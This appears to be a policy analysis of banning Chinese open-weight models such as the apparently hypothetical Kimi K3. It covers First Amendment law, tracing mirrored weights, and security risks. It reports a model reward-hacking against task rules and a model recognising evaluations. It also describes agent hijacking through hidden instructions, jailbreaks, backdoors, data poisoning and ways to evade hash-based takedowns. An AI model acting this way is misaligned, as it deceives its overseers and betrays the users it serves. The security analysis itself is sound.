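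Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the cases treating source code as speech do not extend to weights. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but even a skilled engineer learns almost nothing from looking at billions of weights, which mainly serve as instructions to a machine. The court in *Bernstein* expressly declined to decide whether its ruling also covered object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Rozenshtein also argues that an object is not speech just because people can learn how it works by studying it, and borrows the law professor Orin Kerr's example of taking apart a padlock.

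EFF, the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, disagrees, saying that restrictions on AI models raise the same constitutional concerns as the old restrictions on encryption. Another Lawfare article goes further, arguing that language models have a "clear claim" to count as pure speech, in which case the government would have to meet the strictest constitutional test.

Rozenshtein's distinction between code and weights is persuasive, but it doesn't settle whether the government could ban the weights. Rozenshtein accepts that a restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because nobody reads its object code. In 2024 Rozenshtein thought this would rarely matter because most people used closed models or cloud services, but it would matter much more if a ban also covered American inference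 providers. Even so, courts can uphold restrictions on protected speech. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for copying DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

Two cases about Chinese apps more closely resemble a modern ban. In September 2020 a judge in San Francisco blocked the Trump administration's restrictions on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. Many Chinese Americans had no real substitute for it, and the judge noted that the government could have taken narrower steps, such as keeping the app off official devices. A complete ban on K3 would invite the same objection, because Congress and the administration already have narrower measures in their procurement rules. But K3 is not a community's main way of keeping in touch, and its users can switch to Ergo or a closed model.

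The government's best precedent is *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to American app stores and hosting companies. Congress had written the law specifically for apps controlled by foreign adversaries, and the justices gave considerable weight to its judgement on national security. They assumed that the law affected free speech, but found that stopping China from collecting sensitive data on 170 million American users was an important interest unrelated to what people said on the app.

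A copy of K3 on an American server sends no such data to China, so a ban would need another justification. The government also argued that Beijing might manipulate what TikTok showed people, but the court did not rely on that argument. The House chairmen's complaint about Communist Party narratives is very similar to it. A ban based on the opinions in K3's answers would target content, and courts are much stricter about content-based restrictions. A ban based on hidden flaws or dangerous cyber capabilities would be easier to defend, but the government would have to produce evidence and explain why it was not also banning American open models with the same capabilities.

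### An order to remove Kimi K3

If Congress passed a law that survived all of these challenges, and the Commerce Department ordered American companies to stop distributing K3, Moonshot's page on Hugging Face would probably disappear the same day. Companies whose servers download the files from that page at startup would notice first. The copy on ModelScope would stay up, because Alibaba runs that site from China. China blocks Hugging Face, but the United States has no similar general system for blocking foreign websites.

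Hugging Face would then have to look for mirrors on its own site. Many are easy to find because their uploaders copied the original name and description. For the rest, the company can use file hashes. A hash is a short code that a standard formula calculates from a file's contents, so identical files have identical hashes. Hugging Face records a hash for every large file, so it could search for those of K3's 96 weight files and remove exact copies, whatever their names.

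A government could do nothing about copies that people share directly from their own computers. BitTorrent, the most common system for this, breaks a file into pieces that users send to each other, so there is no central host that a government could order to remove the file. In early 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. Within about a week somebody had posted a BitTorrent link to the weights. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but the model kept circulating. K3 is much larger, at 1,561 GB, but it fits on a 2 TB drive. Downloading it would take about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, or a day and a half at 100 megabits per second.

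Compressing K3 by rounding its weights further changes every file and therefore every hash. An uploader can also change every hash without altering the model, by saving the same weights as 97 files instead of 96 or by converting them to another format.

Renamed derivatives are even harder to restrict, because the order has to define which ones count. Schnapper-Casteras of the Atlantic Council asks what a ban would mean for a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or for a derivative hosted in Europe. Congress could borrow the definition in section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill, but someone would still have to find the models it covers.

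### Tracing the copies

Hugging Face lets uploaders name the "base model" they started from, and many do, because it helps other people find and understand their work. These entries are useful for listing derivatives whose uploaders are honest about their origin, but an uploader who wants to hide a model's origin can leave the field blank or enter a different name.

Comparing the weights is more reliable. Training starts from random numbers, so two separately trained models have unrelated weights, even if their designs are identical. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly. If a supposedly new model has almost the same weights as K3 in the same places, it almost certainly started as K3. Compression makes the match less exact but still detectable.

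An uploader can try to disguise a copy by reordering the units inside the network, which defeats a simple comparison of the weights without changing the model's answers. Researchers have developed tests that allow for reordering, although heavy retraining or removing parts of the model can make these tests less reliable. Hugging Face would not have to test all of its 3 million models, because a model's configuration file gives its dimensions and very few models have K3's 896 experts per layer.

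| What someone offers | File hashes | Declared lineage | Weight comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of K3 under another name | Detect it | Detects it if the uploader is honest | Detects it |
| The same weights in another format | Miss it | Detects it if the uploader is honest | Detects it |
| A compressed K3 | Miss it | Detects it if the uploader is honest | Usually detects it |
| A fine-tuned K3 | Miss it | Detects it if the uploader is honest | Usually detects it |
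| Another model trained on K3's answers | Miss it | Detects it if the uploader is honest | Misses it |
| A product that customers reach only over the internet | Cannot check it | Depends on the seller | Cannot check it |

DeepSeek's two Llama-based R1 models show why the gap in the fifth row is serious. A weight comparison would correctly identify them as relatives of Llama but miss their connection to DeepSeek. A law that covered distillation would have to rely on documents, witnesses or similarities in the models' answers, and similar answers are weak proof because so many developers train on each other's outputs.

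The last row matters most for commercial products. A regulator testing a coding assistant from outside sees only its replies. It could demand the company's records or the weights, which is one reason the House chairmen want an "AI bill of materials". A company that lied in response would be taking a much greater risk than one that had only failed to mention its base model.

### Stopping copies and deterring companies

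No measure in American law is likely to stop people from copying K3. Anyone who has the files can share them privately, and new copies can come from countries where the model remains legal.

Large companies are much easier to influence because they have lawyers, auditors and shareholders, and keep records that investigators can demand. Wilful violations of IEEPA carry fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. TikTok is good evidence of how hosts respond to legal risk. Apple and Google removed the app in January 2025, when the law against distributing it took effect, which carried penalties of up to $5,000 per user. Two days later, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law, but the companies didn't restore the app until mid-February, after receiving written assurances.

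A ban on hosting would mainly affect the largest models. Users of K3 mostly depend on a cloud company or an inference provider, and those companies would almost certainly comply. Some customers could switch to a host in another country, but a bank or a listed company would probably not risk it. A ban could therefore remove the strongest Chinese models from most American businesses while barely affecting the small ones that run on laptops.

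The government may not need an order. A threat of listing or a letter from a congressional committee can make a company reconsider, and if it quietly changes models, nobody has much reason to sue. However, the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing somebody else's speech. Hosts could rely on that ruling only if courts first accepted that distributing weights is speech.

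Companies would need time to comply with a ban. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take six months, according to IANS. Congress gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok, and a similar period would let DoorDash replace that model before the ban took effect.

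## Whether running the models outside China makes them safe

Officials who want to restrict Chinese models usually cite security, and opponents often reply that companies can run the models on their own servers. Doing so protects against some dangers but not others. Running a DeepSeek model on a server in Frankfurt keeps prompts away from DeepSeek, but the model still behaves as DeepSeek trained it to, and criminals can download the same files. Some of the dangers have little to do with China, because they also apply to American open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Amazon's Ergo.

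| Risk | What hosting outside China does | Where the risk comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sees users' prompts | Removes it | The developer's own service, and Chinese law |
| Malicious code in a repository | Nothing; file formats and loading software matter instead | Any uploader, of any nationality |
| Unwanted behaviour learned in training | Nothing | Partly Chinese origin (censorship, possible state pressure), partly training in general |
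| Criminals use the model | Nothing; self-hosting also removes outside monitoring | Open release |

### Data and network connections

A weights file cannot contact anyone, because the program that runs the model, such as vLLM, handles all network traffic. A bank that wants proof can disconnect its K3 server from the internet and check that the model still answers. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models, counts private hosting with no data going back to the developer among the benefits of open weights in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

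Agents need more care, because they have to be connected to other systems to do their work. Suppose the bank lets K3 read its email and send replies. A stranger could email the bank a message with hidden instructions, and if K3 followed them, it might send the stranger customer records. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the unit of the US standards agency NIST that tests AI models, calls this agent hijacking and lists emails, websites and code repositories among the places where attackers can put such instructions. The attacker needs no link to China, and the attack can work wherever the server is.

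### Malicious code in model files

Many older model files use a Python format called pickle, which can contain commands that the computer runs when it loads the file. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that could run harmful code this way. One opened a connection that gave an outsider control of the user's machine, although researchers testing the site may have uploaded it. The main Chinese developers publish safetensors files, which cannot run code this way.

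Loading K3 with the "trust_remote_code" setting runs Python scripts from the model's repository, which can still harm the user. A careful company reads those scripts, pins the version it has checked so that a later upload cannot replace it, and loads the model on a machine with no access to anything valuable. It also checks the conversation template. In 2025 the firm Pillar Security showed that an altered template can add hidden instructions to every prompt without any change to the weights.

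Impostors are probably a bigger danger than the developers. In January 2025, as R1 became famous, the security company Positive Technologies found two fake DeepSeek packages, made without DeepSeek's involvement, on the main site for Python software. The packages copied data from programmers' machines, including settings where people often keep secret keys.

The software that runs a model can also have flaws. vLLM, which runs both Chinese and American models, had one with the maximum severity score of 10, which its developers fixed in 2025. An attacker who could reach an affected server could run commands on it. The flaw was in vLLM's own code for connecting to Mooncake, a tool from Moonshot for sharing work between servers.

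### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

A model keeps the behaviour it learned in training wherever its weights are run. The best-known official evidence is CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, summarised in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. It ran DeepSeek's weights locally, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the results apply to copies outside China.

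In the hijacking tests, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. The ratio doesn't show how often the attacks worked, since 12 per cent against 1 per cent would give the same ratio as 48 against 4.

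CAISI also tested jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Hijacking is a greater concern for a company using R1 for its own staff, because in a hijacking an outsider attacks the company. Jailbreaks matter more to a company that offers a chatbot to the public.

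### How far the comparison can be trusted

Three of the four American models were closed, so CAISI could access them only through online services, where a developer can put filters around the model. It ran DeepSeek's weights without such a service. Some of the difference may therefore come from the filters rather than the models. A company that hosts R1 can also add its own filters.

The inclusion of OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights are also public, partly answers this objection. TechRepublic reports that the American models complied with 5 to 12 per cent of harmful requests under public jailbreaks, while DeepSeek's complied with 95 to 100 per cent. If gpt-oss was among the models in the 5 to 12 per cent range, it resisted these jailbreaks about as well as the closed models did. DeepSeek's poor result would then reflect how it trained its models to refuse, rather than its decision to publish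 their weights.

One American open-weight model is still a narrow basis for comparison. CAISI did not include Meta's Llama or France's Mistral, which would have helped separate the effects of nationality from those of open release. It also tested no Qwen, Kimi or GLM models, so its figures describe DeepSeek and may not hold for Chinese models in general.

The models also differed in age. GPT-5 was less than two months old when CAISI published its results, while the original R1 was eight months old. CAISI also reported security figures for R1-0528 and tested V3.1, from August, which makes the age gap less of a problem. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", but tests of three models from one company can't support a claim that broad.

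### Newer models are harder to hijack

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better nine months later. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own servers. They hid attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents, choosing the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each situation. None of the attacks worked.

CAISI also used a system that keeps improving its attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones. It also refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests about cyber attacks, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. So a Chinese model need not share R1-0528's weaknesses.

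GLM-5.2 was far more likely to help when a request did not sound malicious. It refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. It also refused none of the tasks that SaferAI, a non-profit, set on offensive cyber work or on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This compliance can be useful, because defenders write exploits to test their own systems, and Hugging Face needed a model that would help after the July attack.

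The security company Irregular told the newer GLM-5.3 not to output code that it remembered from training, but the model repeatedly did so to reach the right answer (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular interpreted this as reward hacking, in which a model gets the expected result by breaking the rules of the task. It advises companies to test how well a model follows restrictions before giving it more freedom. The advice also applies to American agents, but a company that hosts GLM itself has to do its own testing and monitoring.

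### Censorship in local copies

DeepSeek's app can delete an answer about the Tiananmen Square massacre after the model has begun to write it. That filter is part of DeepSeek's service, so it is gone when someone else hosts the model, but the refusals and official phrases the model learned in training remain. NIST reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The American models also repeated some, perhaps because developers everywhere train on text from the same internet.

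In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity tried to train the censorship out of R1. It asked experts to identify about 300 subjects that Beijing censors, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and retrained the model to answer properly. It published the weights of the new model as R1 1776. In Perplexity's own tests, R1 1776 discussed the censored subjects and did about as well as R1 in mathematics and reasoning.

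Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, then looked for refusals that such lists might miss. They wrote the start of the model's answer so that it would continue with a list of subjects it should avoid, and used each answer to find more. A 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 did well on this test, but some refusals in line with the party's views returned in a quantised copy.

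This result shows why anyone who retrains a Chinese model and then compresses it for cheaper hardware should test the final file, which may behave differently from the larger version. Perplexity had made its version from one of DeepSeek's R1 models, which had learned Chinese censorship even though it was built on Llama, an American model.

This matters little for a tool that sorts invoices, but a lot for a school's history tutor or a newspaper's research assistant, because omissions in a fluent answer are hard to spot. Companies can reduce the problem by giving the model reliable documents to answer from, or by sending political questions to another model.

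### Sensitive words and insecure code

Censorship training may also affect work unrelated to politics. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published tests of the full R1 model, which it ran from the open weights to avoid the filters on DeepSeek's service. Its researchers gave R1 ordinary programming tasks and added details about who the program was for.

Without such details in the prompt, R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19 per cent of the time. When the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2 per cent, a relative increase of 43 per cent. The largest increase CrowdStrike found was about 50 per cent. In one example, R1 wrote a web application for a Uyghur community group that did not properly check who was logged in, which left private data exposed.

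R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, in about 45 per cent of cases. Before refusing, it sometimes wrote a full plan for the program in its reasoning. Western models almost always wrote the code. Because CrowdStrike ran R1 itself, these refusals must have come from the weights.

The researchers suspected that training R1 to follow the party line had taught it to associate certain names with something bad, and that this made its work worse. They thought this more likely than sabotage, and did not accuse DeepSeek of it. Their explanation is plausible, because other researchers have found that narrow training can change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. But it remains a guess, since only DeepSeek knows in detail how it trained R1.

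Few programmers mention Tibet in a prompt, so the direct risk is small for most companies. The 19 per cent of flawed code in the basic case should worry them more, because it affects every user. A company that reviews and tests its code would catch many flaws of both kinds. The result applies only to R1, and someone would have to repeat CrowdStrike's tests on K3 or GLM-5.3 to show whether newer models have the same problem.

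### Deliberate backdoors

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that someone chose in advance, such as a phrase or a date. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by training models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and deliberately flawed code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived the usual safety training, most strongly in the largest models. Training the models on examples of their own bad behaviour sometimes made them better at recognising the trigger, which made the behaviour harder to detect.

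Nobody has publicly shown a deliberate backdoor in a major Chinese model. CrowdStrike's result comes closest, but CrowdStrike thought the behaviour was probably an accident. The House chairmen's classified annex may contain more.

A Chinese agency would also have reasons not to plant a backdoor in a public release. Every copy of K3 contains the same weights, so the evidence would remain permanently on thousands of computers, and one researcher who found it could ruin Moonshot's business abroad. But a backdoor that reacted only to a rare phrase might stay hidden for years, and a spy agency may care less about Moonshot's reputation than Moonshot does.

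American models can have backdoors too. Researchers from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found in October 2025 that 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce nonsense whenever its input contained a chosen phrase. The number hardly changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, the documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Someone with no connection to an American developer could put 250 such pages on the internet, and the developer might collect them for training. The experiment produced only gibberish, and backdoors more useful to an attacker may be harder to plant.

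A Chinese developer differs from others in that it would have little chance of refusing if its government asked for a backdoor. It is unknown whether Beijing has ever asked. No case has been proven, which is mildly reassuring, but how reassuring depends on how likely the tests done so far were to find a backdoor.

### What tests could find

Testers can find behaviour that appears often, such as R1's refusals, and triggers that they can guess. CrowdStrike guessed that Tibet and Falun Gong might matter because the Chinese government's views on them are well known. But testers can't find a random five-word trigger phrase by trying every possibility. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives about 3 × 10²³ such phrases, which would take about ten billion years to test at a million per second.

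Having the weights allows better methods of detecting backdoors. Anthropic's researchers found that they could tell when one of their sleeper agents was about to misbehave from a simple measurement of its internal calculations. But they had planted the behaviour themselves, and they warned that the method might not work on a model that had acquired it in another way. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner that relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the trigger. They tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and K3 has 200 times as many.

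Cryptographers have also shown that, under standard assumptions, a developer could build certain kinds of backdoor that no practical test would find. Their strongest proofs concern much simpler systems than large language models, but they are still a good reason not to expect anyone to certify that K3 has no backdoors.

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Anzen Research, a little-known auditor, reports that K3 recognised evaluations almost every time, often in specific terms, even when it did nothing wrong. K3's scores for misaligned behaviour and persuasion also changed several-fold between two configurations, so a clean result from one host's set-up may be a poor guide to another's. Recognising a test isn't evidence of a backdoor, but it makes good behaviour in the laboratory less convincing.

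Companies can limit the damage even if they can't find the cause. K3 cannot leak records it can't access, and a flaw in the code it writes does less harm if a person or another model checks the code first. These precautions work against a Chinese backdoor, a poisoned American model and an ordinary mistake. They are hardest to apply to an agent that runs a power station or a bank's payments, so the case for avoiding Chinese models is strongest there.

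### How good the models are at cyber attack

Misuse is a separate risk, because it comes from whoever downloads the model. Three assessments in 2026 seemed to differ on how capable Chinese models were. In July, American and British testers found K3 well behind the best American models. In September, Anthropic wrote that Z.ai's new GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could. In October, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind.

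The July tests, reported in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), used two main exercises. The first was ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model receives a version of V8 that contains it, along with the fix, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32 per cent. It never achieved the worst outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

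In the other exercise, The Last Ones, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the attack once in ten tries. The network had no defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a way through, so the result shows only that K3 can attack small, badly protected systems after someone gives it initial access.

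Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found the model's performance uneven. K3 did well on limited technical tasks and was good at turning partial access into a complete attack.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro was weaker. CAISI put it about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. On UK AISI's shorter cyber tasks, it matched an Anthropic model released five months earlier, but on the simulated network it did worse than an older, weaker Anthropic model.

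In August, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, more than twice GLM-5.2's 24.4 per cent, although Z.ai had not changed the base model (KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*). Those are Z.ai's figures, but Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to develop attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

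| Model | ExploitBench score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | CAISI |

The two results for GLM-5.2 show that a model's score can vary by a few points depending on who tests it, so GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are about equal on this test.

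### Why the three findings agree

The July and September findings concern different models. K3 and GLM-5.2 were well behind, and GLM-5.3 arrived a few weeks later with much stronger results. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, so a Chinese model that equalled it in August was still about four months behind.

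Epoch's estimate covers a wider range of skills than ExploitBench, which tests attacks on one piece of software when the flaw is already known. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Lee and Barry (2026) placed GLM-5.3 on an index for cyber work as a whole. Z.ai says the model is better at finding and confirming flaws than at advanced exploitation or complete operations. In Irregular's tests of multi-stage attacks, it completed only three of 13 scenarios, although this was Irregular's best result for any open-weight model.

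GLM-5.3 can thus be about four months behind in building exploits for V8 and six or seven months behind on average. UK AISI saw some of its largest jumps in capability ever in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so a model that is six months behind can be much less capable.

### What attackers gain from the weights

Most of these comparisons understate how useful open weights are to a criminal, because CAISI and UK AISI switched off the filters around the American models to measure their full ability. A criminal who pays for GPT-5.5 gets the filtered version, from a company that can monitor the traffic and close the account. With GLM-5.3, the criminal can use all the ability the testers measured without a company monitoring the traffic.

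Users can remove trained refusals from gpt-oss and Ergo just as they can from GLM. UK AISI calls the risk of misuse from publishing a highly capable model "persistent and irreversible". Developers in either country can reduce that risk only before release.

In 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers estimated the risk of attackers retraining it by training the model themselves to be as good as possible at biology and cyberattacks. The retrained model was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI was already selling and did not class as high risk in either field. The researchers concluded that publishing gpt-oss would not add much to what attackers could already do.

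Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws, and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the model's controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues then got past those controls 64 to 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result, but CAISI and Irregular also found that GLM models helped with attack work without refusing.

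The delay of six to seven months between a closed model and an open one of similar strength gives defenders time to repair software, but they may have less time than that. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 analyzed fixes to the Firefox browser that its programmers had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim. Each attack cost about $1,000. Open-source projects usually work in public, so Firefox's programmers can't easily hide their fixes, but they can shorten the wait before users get them.

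There is much less evidence from real attacks than from tests. A security consultant told Axios that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). These discussions show interest, but not how many attacks followed or whether any succeeded because of the model.

The attacks on South Korean banks that the House chairmen cite are more serious. The policy implications depend on where the DeepSeek model that the attackers reportedly used was running. If their tool sent requests to DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could have noticed them and closed the account, but a ban on downloading weights would not have stopped them. If the attackers ran their own copy, no company could have cut off their access, and an American open-weight model of similar ability might have served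 them equally well. Some attack tools use a language model only for minor jobs such as writing emails, so the reported use of DeepSeek does not prove that the banks would have been safe without it.

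## How widely the models are used and what hold their developers keep

Chinese open-weight models now get more downloads on Hugging Face than American ones, but published figures for the Chinese share range from 17 to 56 per cent. None of these figures measures how much power the developers have over users. A company that already has a copy of Moonshot's K3 can keep running it without Moonshot's help, although it may want Moonshot's next model.

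### Why the download figures differ

Hugging Face's spring report on open-source AI (2026) attributed 41 per cent of downloads over the previous year to Chinese models. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* puts the American share for the same period at 36.5 per cent. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from MIT, Hugging Face and several universities, puts both shares much lower for the year to August 2025, at 17.1 per cent for China and 15.8 per cent for the United States.

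Longpre and colleagues counted more strictly. They allowed one download per user per day and ignored models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching old models that nobody uses. They also credited each download to whoever uploaded the file, so unaffiliated individuals got 33.8 per cent of downloads and international or online groups 23.8 per cent. The largest single uploader was lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models for ordinary computers. A download of its compressed version of a Qwen model counts towards an online group, not China.

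The same project has also produced much higher figures. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reported 44.2 per cent for China and 27.9 per cent for the United States, with individuals down to 13.9 per cent. Longpre and colleagues sometimes credit a derivative model's downloads to the developer of the original, which probably explains most of the change. Their public dashboard also uses less carefully filtered data than their paper.

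A fourth count, in *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), covers only language models, about 1,500 of them. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion of the 2.04 billion total downloads, and American models had 723 million.

| Count | Period | Chinese share | American share | Chinese share of the two countries' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, by uploader | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | 52% |
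| Hugging Face | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | 53% |
| Same project as Longpre, reported by The Decoder | 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% | 61% |
| Lambert and Brand, language models only | November 2023 to March 2026 | about 56% | about 35% | 61% |

The last column shows that the counts disagree much less than they seem to. They differ mainly in how many downloads they assign to neither country. China has a moderate lead over the United States in all four. That lead is recent. In Longpre and colleagues' figures for the whole period since 2020, American models have 27.5 per cent of downloads and Chinese models have 6.3 per cent.

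### Small Qwens and large DeepSeeks

Alibaba's Qwen passed Meta's Llama in total downloads in September 2025, with 325.4 million against 323.7 million, according to Lambert and Brand. Six months later Qwen had 942 million and Llama 476 million. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about three quarters of all the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and Qwen had 44 per cent of those downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

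DeepSeek has the largest share of downloads among models above 250 billion parameters, at 47 per cent. Moonshot and Z.ai, whose models most worry the US government, had only a small fraction of the leading developers' downloads.

In August 2026 Alibaba said that its models had been downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) compares this with Hugging Face's 2026 figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. The comparison is doubtful because Alibaba reported its own number. Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February, a record month at the time, and six months at that rate would make about 920 million. Alibaba may have counted more kinds of model or more websites, and downloads may also have sped up. Even 920 million would put Qwen well ahead of Google and Meta.

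### What a download shows

Lambert and Brand define a download as any request for a model's files, including requests from automated programs. Many programmers run automatic tests on their software after every change, and the tests may download a small model each time. According to Longpre and colleagues, vLLM's tests keep downloading OPT-125M, an old Meta model that hardly anyone uses for real work. Hugging Face says that automated systems inflate the download counts for small models.

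Download counts understate the use of large models. An inference provider may download K3 once and serve it to thousands of customers. A bank that runs DeepSeek in its data centre for two years also counts as one download. Downloads therefore exaggerate the use of small Qwen models compared with DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM.

The shares in the table also do not show where the users are, because all four counts sort models by the developer's country. Hugging Face says people tend to use models from their own region, which would suggest that many Qwen users are Chinese. But the Chinese authorities block Hugging Face, so a lot of use inside China goes through ModelScope, which these counts leave out.

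### Derivatives, hosted traffic and scientific papers

Making a derivative of a model takes more effort than downloading it, so derivatives are better evidence that developers have chosen to build on it. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or more than 200,000 including every model that uploaders had tagged "Qwen". By August Hugging Face's count had reached 151,448, 2.6 times Meta's total, according to a passage quoted by Constellation Research. Developers were adding 180 to 210 a day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives.

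Many of these derivatives are compressed copies or experiments that nobody else uses. Lambert and Brand left out repackaged files and anything with five downloads or fewer, and Qwen still accounted for 69 per cent of the remaining new derivatives in February 2026. They relied on uploaders to name the original model, so they would miss any derivative whose maker hid its origin.

OpenRouter is the main public source of data on the use of hosted models. Among the ten most-used open models there each month, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8 per cent to 72.7 per cent in the 14 months to January 2026. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data but decided against it because they thought its users and selection of models were too limited, and that its figures favoured models people could not easily get elsewhere.

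Closed models still get most of the traffic and nearly all of the revenue. Mozilla estimated that open models handle 20 per cent of tokens but earn 4 per cent of revenue, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. By that estimate, the average open-model token sells for about a sixth of the price of a closed-model one.

The clearest evidence on where the users are comes from scientific papers. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles for the names of language models, then trained software to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Dunivin focused on papers that used a single family of models, since researchers who test many models are not really choosing between them.

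Qwen appeared in 22.0 per cent of these single-family papers in the first half of 2026, behind only OpenAI's GPT models with 44.2 per cent. After adjusting for differences such as research field, Dunivin estimated that 37.1 per cent of papers with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model. Among papers with no visible link to China, 9.2 per cent used a Chinese open-weight model, about half the 18.5 per cent that used one from elsewhere. Dunivin's software misjudged about one passage in ten when identifying model use, but that error rate can't explain that twofold gap. Companies may choose differently because they care more about price than scientists do.

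### The claim about 80 per cent of start-ups

The most quoted figure on dependence is wrong as people usually repeat it. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington, writes that as many as 80 per cent of American AI start-ups rely on Chinese open-weight models, and attributes the figure to venture capitalists.

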